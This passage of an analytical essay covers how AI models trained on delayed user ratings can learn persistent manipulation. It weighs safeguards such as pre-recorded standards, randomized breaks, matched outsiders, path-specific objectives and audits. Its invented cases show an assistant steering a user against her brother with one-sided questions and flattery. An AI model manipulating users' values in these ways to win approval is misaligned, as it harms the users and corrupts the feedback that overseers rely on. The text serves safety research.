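The tests of disclosure and the ability to question best distinguish these three people, and both concern how the change happened. Neither can be applied mechanically, because a thorough enough manipulation could pass the first and a firm commitment could fail the second. They are more useful for identifying possible manipulation than for ruling it out.

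### The same ratings and opposite verdicts

Mara and Lena could give exactly the same scores. Each would have scored the outcome very low in April, and each scores it high in June. But most people would object to what happened to Mara and welcome what happened to Lena.

As with Bob and Diana, the scores are the same but the circumstances lead to opposite judgments, so Carroll and colleagues concluded that scores alone may not be enough to determine what a system should do.

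An obvious objection is that the numbers omit relevant information. If it matters that Mara saw only half the evidence and Lena saw all of it, a proper description should include that difference, and the two cases would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they answer that it would be very hard in practice to get people to report everything relevant, especially as scores.

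The difficulty is greater with a delayed rating. The rating doesn't record which memories the assistant asked about, what the assistant left out, or whom the person could still turn to. Lena could report most of these facts if asked. Mara couldn't, because she doesn't know that there was anything to leave out. Her rating can show that she approves, but judging whether the influence on her was legitimate requires facts from another source.

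## What can be added to a delayed rating?

Facts about how a conversation changed someone can come from the user beforehand, from people who never had the conversation, or from records of what happened afterwards. Developers could also change what the training rewards, or collect delayed ratings without training on them. Each of these would catch some persistent manipulation and miss some, and most would also flag some good advice as manipulation.

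### Asking before the conversation

Before Mara describes the quarrel, the developer could ask her what she hopes for and which outcome she would regret. In April she might write that she wants to understand her brother and would hate to lose him. The developer can then compare her June rating with that note. This helps because by June she may misremember what she wanted in April.

Manipulation can still go undetected if the note is vague, since "understand my brother" fits the conversations she had. It can also go undetected if the assistant reads the note, because the assistant can present everything it does in her own terms. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows someone's values and emotional vulnerabilities could find the framings most likely to overcome their resistance. This is a reason to keep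 the note from the assistant, although an assistant that knew what Tom wanted could help him better.

The standards people state may also depend on how they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes attempts to steer stated preferences by redesigning the interface, including one experiment that changed only the question. A company could choose questions that lead people to write notes almost any outcome would satisfy. If someone has already used the assistant for a year, the assistant will have influenced their note, so the note can only help detect changes that happened after it was written.

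The main drawback is that Lena's conversation would look like a failure, because her note would have said she wanted to stop annoying her husband. The closest evidence comes from the recommender penalty, which relied partly on users' earlier preferences, so the system may have kept recommending things they no longer liked.

### A break or an explanation before the rating

If users stop using the assistant for a period before the survey, it cannot keep renewing its influence on them during that time. The developer would have to choose at random who takes the break, since people who stay away by choice are unusual. If 85 per cent of those who kept using the assistant approved of an earlier conversation, against 60 per cent of those who took a month off, continued contact would account for 25 percentage points of approval.

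The other 60 per cent could still include a lot of manipulation, because a break removes only influence that fades, as the persistence calculation showed. The 25 points could also include good help. Tom might lapse during a month with nobody to plan his evenings with, and then doubt that the conversations did anything for him. A compulsory break could do real harm to someone in distress. Judging by the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, a long break would probably remove much political influence, but the follow-up gives little evidence about self-image or about people who talk to an assistant every day.

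Developers could also explain the assistant's methods before asking for a rating. If they gave the explanation to a random half of users, the difference in approval between the two groups would show how much approval depends on not knowing the methods. Anderson and colleagues want providers to state what each mode is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Such a statement is easy to write but too general to tell Mara that the assistant never asked about her brother's kindnesses. Developers can disclose only the methods they know about, so someone would first have to notice this omission.

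As Mara's and Tom's cases showed, people can also approve of manipulation after an explanation, or turn against good help because of the explanation. The conspiracy research gives some hope that honest influence survives an explanation, but it had no manipulative chatbot for comparison, so it can't show that dishonest influence fails to survive one.

### Comparisons and outside records

Users can't know how they would have fared with a different assistant, but a company can measure the average difference by randomly assigning some of them to a plain assistant trained without late ratings. If the groups are large, later differences between them come from the assistants. This safeguard has the best record of those discussed here. Random assignment revealed the shifts in opinion among X's users and the apparent harm to the boys McCord studied, which the boys' own later evaluations had not shown.

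If a company randomly assigns users to a new assistant or a plain one, what it learns depends on what it compares. If it compares only late approval, an assistant that manipulates people into approving will look like an improvement. If the plain assistant also flatters people, the comparison can miss flattery altogether. Averages can also hide a policy that manipulates a few people and treats everyone else well. Random assignment doesn't itself block legitimate change, but a rule that the new assistant must change people no more than the plain one would rule out better teaching and better therapy.

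The company therefore needs outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion. For study-level evaluation, Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire about flourishing. Both would help against flattery whose effect wears off. But users fill them in themselves, and Mara, who sees the break with her brother as a liberation, might report that her life has improved. Medical records, debts or a friend's account would be more independent.

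Mara could pass those checks as well, because losing a brother may not affect her health or her bank balance. Lena might fail them, since she now has less money and a smaller home. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as good, and asking users was supposed to spare the company that decision. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that following people over time could encourage surveillance. They want the measurement to be opt-in and minimal, which protects users but makes the sample less representative.

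### Changing whose standards count

The alternative to adding checks is to change the objective. Besides real-time, initial and final reward, Carroll and colleagues examine five others:

- Natural shifts reward scores each step by the standards the user would probably have had by then without the system: Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no contact) *R*(θ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁).
- Constrained real-time reward uses the standards the user actually holds at each step, but allows only policies that do not influence the user at all, so P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | no contact).
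- Myopic reward counts only the current step, *R*(θₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), and ignores everything after it.
- Privileged reward treats one cognitive state, θ*, as the right judge of every step: Σₜ *R*(θ*, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁).
- ParetoUD allows only policies that every version of the user rates at least as highly as no contact, and picks one that cannot be made better for one version without making it worse for another.

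The table shows what a system would do under each objective if everyone starts in their original state. In the clickbait example, the paper treats ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing.

| Objective | Bob and the conspiracy content | Derek, the would-be poet | The news reader | Diana on the couch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
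| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait at first | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

Natural shifts reward would probably protect Mara. In the invented figures used earlier, she had a 5 per cent chance of turning against her brother without the assistant, and scored the outcome at −100 before the change and +60 after it. Her conversations would earn 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 60 = −92 points. But the same objective would penalise helping Lena if she would otherwise have stayed with her husband and kept her old standards. It can also reward bad influence. A reader who had seen only ordinary news would never have become disillusioned with clickbait, so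 the system uses the preferences they would have had and keeps serving clickbait after they have become disillusioned.

Constrained real-time reward prevents bad influence by forbidding all influence on a person's cognitive state. That state includes beliefs, so even telling someone a useful fact could break the rule. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

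Myopic reward removes the incentive for long plans, but it still rewards flattery and clickbait, which work immediately. *MONA* (2025) proposes a variant in which the system optimises one step at a time, but each step's reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand earns no extra approval, so the system has no incentive to learn it. With an assistant, the person judging a reply would also be someone other than the user it changes. *MONA* deliberately trades multi-step exploits for single-step ones, which it considers easier to address. The method might miss Mara's case, since each question about her brother looks harmless on its own. If the overseer only predicted what users will later approve of, the original problem would return.

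Privileged reward works if the developer picks the right judge. Carroll and colleagues discuss one candidate from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2004 proposed relying on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can put Mara in that state and ask her. To choose a state she can actually be in, the developer has to make the same judgement about her and her brother that the late rating was meant to supply.

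### Why unambiguous desirability may permit only inaction

ParetoUD is the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees that no version of the user does worse than with no system at all. Let EU(θ, π) be the average total score that the user in cognitive state θ would give to what happens under policy π. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, no contact) for every θ in Θ.

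Some influence meets this condition. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook prefers cooking and the one who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but every version agrees that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore push Taylor towards either career. The rule doesn't require comparing one version's 50 points with another's 80, because each version uses only its own standards to compare the policy with having no contact with the system.

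But this also gives every version of the user a veto. By natural Bob's standards, each piece of conspiracy content is 110 points worse than being left alone, so a policy that shows him even one piece fails, however much the converted Bob would enjoy it. Tired Diana vetoes the nudges in the same way. Leaving the user alone always passes because it is the baseline, and it is the only option that passes when two versions disagree about everything else. Θ also includes every state that the system could bring about, so even a version of the user that only manipulation could produce gets a veto. Carroll and colleagues say that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

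A company could approximate the rule by asking users at several times, such as on a good evening and a bad one. This would reveal some disagreements, but the company can't ask versions of the user that never come about. Some manipulation could also satisfy the rule. Suppose the assistant uses made-up medical claims to frighten Tom into getting sober. If every version of him wants to be sober and none knows the claims are false, they may all prefer this to no contact with the assistant.

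### Removing the reward for changing someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train a system so that it gains nothing from the changes it causes in a person. The method doesn't try to specify which changes are good.

They divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A person's preferences or political beliefs could be delicate. The developer then picks a default action, *ā*, and scores any other action *a* by

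*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

where *U* is the total reward and *Z*(*ā*) is how the delicate part would have developed under the default. The action gets credit for its effects on everything except the delicate part. The name "path-specific" comes from following its effects along some causal paths and blocking others.

In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could shove them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by shoving them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. It can respond to changes in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

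In Mara's case, the default might be an even-handed question about her brother. If the assistant asked a leading question instead, training would score it by how Mara would have judged the conversation if she held the view of him she would have formed after the even-handed question. Turning her against him would then not raise the assistant's score.

It might turn her against him anyway. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They tested this on the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues used, with readers' interests as the delicate part. They tried three ways of estimating how those interests would have developed: holding them at their starting point, assuming a simple rule of change, and simulating a service that picks articles at random. All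 three slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, because even random articles cause some drift in that simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences. Someone who confides mainly in one assistant has fewer of these influences. Agreeing with people can help comfort them, but it can also entrench their beliefs as a side effect.

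The method allows legitimate change but stops rewarding it. An assistant would have no incentive to help Lena understand her marriage unless the developer decided that such understanding was not delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call that choice a complicated ethical decision. They add that beliefs are hard to observe, and that beyond a single step no experiment can measure the required effects without further assumptions. Simulations can supply those assumptions, but Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in simple simulated worlds, not on language models or real people.

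### An invented audit

A company can still estimate roughly how users would judge a conversation if it hadn't changed them. It could ask people who gave similar answers beforehand but never had the conversation. The numbers in the following audit are invented.

A company randomly assigns users to a new assistant trained on delayed ratings or to a plain one. Users record their standards before the first conversation and give a rating six weeks later. For each conversation, the company also finds someone who recorded similar standards but hasn't used either assistant. That person reads the conversation and an account of what happened afterwards, then says whether they approve.

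| | New policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve six weeks later | 88% | 75% |
| Matched outsiders who approve of the same conversations | 41% | 72% |
| Gap | 47 points | 3 points |

A company that looked only at the top row would release the new policy, but the second row shows that people who started with similar standards mostly dislike what it does. With 1,000 conversations in each group, chance could shift either gap by about four points. Chance could therefore explain the plain policy's entire gap, but the new policy's gap is far too large for that.

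Comparing against the plain policy also rules out some innocent explanations. Living through a conversation may always feel different from reading about it, and the matching may be imperfect, but both problems should affect the two groups about equally.

The gap still doesn't prove manipulation. Good teaching or therapy could produce a gap of the same size, because it changes what people understand or care about. Outsiders matched to Lena in April might well object to a conversation that ended her marriage. But the audit does help the company decide where to look. In between 47 and 59 per cent of the new policy's conversations, the user approved and the outsider did not.

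The company could read a sample of these and look for one-sided questions, praise for agreeing, or discouragement from talking to anyone else. It could also recruit more outsiders and give them a balanced account of the facts the users had learned. If their approval rose from 41 to 80 per cent, information would explain most of the gap, as it might in Lena's case. If it rose only to 45 per cent, the remaining gap might be due to steering, but it might also be due to something a written account can't convey, such as what sober evenings are like.

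A small gap doesn't prove that the new policy is safe either. If the policy manipulated only 2 per cent of users, as the assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, the gap would widen by at most about two points, which might be too small to distinguish from chance. The outsiders could also find a manipulative conversation as persuasive as the user did. And if nearly everyone used such assistants, the company would struggle to find outsiders who hadn't been influenced by one.

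### Using the ratings for audit or for training

Having found the gap, the company might want to train the assistant to close it. It could reward late approval, *A*, minus a penalty for the gap between that and the outsiders' approval, *M*:

*A* − λ(*A* − *M*) = (1 − λ)*A* + λ*M*.

This resembles the recommender penalty. With the numbers above, the new policy still scores higher than the plain one under a weak penalty, with λ below about 0.3. A full penalty, with λ = 1, leaves only *M*. The assistant would then learn to hold conversations that look good to strangers, who haven't lived with the results, and the developer would lose most of the benefit of delaying the rating.

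If late approval is used only for audit, no update makes the assistant better at producing approval or at passing the test. An audit also doesn't block legitimate change, and a person can look into a suspicious gap before acting on it. Anderson and colleagues recommend rerunning the same evaluations after every major update, which would show whether a new version had become more affirming.

Simulations by Krueger and colleagues suggest that manipulation could still arise if the company chose between versions by their late approval. This pressure is much weaker than that from training on every conversation, and using the audit only to stop a release, not to rank candidates, would reduce it further.

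Liang and colleagues found that training with hindsight made shopping advice much more honest, and a company that used late information only for audits would lose that improvement. It could instead train on late information about facts that users can check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and keep late approval of personal advice for audits.

Anderson and colleagues require validation before any training. To guard against persistent manipulation, that validation has to use something other than the user's own later answers. If a user's late approval matches their reported life satisfaction, both may reflect the same changed outlook.

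### Which safeguards cover each other

Standards recorded beforehand work best when combined with matched outsiders and a balanced account of the facts. Comparing the outcomes with those standards would flag both Mara and Lena, since neither would have accepted her outcome in April. Outsiders given a balanced account could then distinguish the two cases, because Lena's choice makes sense to those who know how controlling relationships work, while Mara's may not make sense to those who have heard about her brother's kindnesses. That account is hard to obtain because Mara's transcripts contain only his slights.

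Random assignment also has to be combined with outside records, because it can show what the assistant caused only if the outcome is measured in a way the assistant hasn't influenced. Records alone show how users are doing, but not whether the assistant is responsible. A randomly assigned break, followed by an explanation for half the users, could test for approval that depends on frequent contact and for approval that depends on ignorance. The assistant would be less likely to learn to score well on these measures if they were all kept out of the reward.

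This combination would be weakest against an assistant that changes people's values without visibly affecting their health, work or finances, if they still approve of the change after learning about it. Matched outsiders might object to the change, but they would also object to some of the changes that good therapy produces.

No one knows how well the safeguards would work together. Researchers have used random assignment and outside records for decades. But Anderson and colleagues argue for delayed follow-ups without testing them, and the five objectives have been worked out only on small mathematical examples. To measure how often the audit misses a case like Mara's or wrongly flags one like Lena's, researchers would need conversations in which they knew whether the assistant had manipulated someone. To create manipulative ones deliberately, they would have to leave participants misled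 for six weeks.
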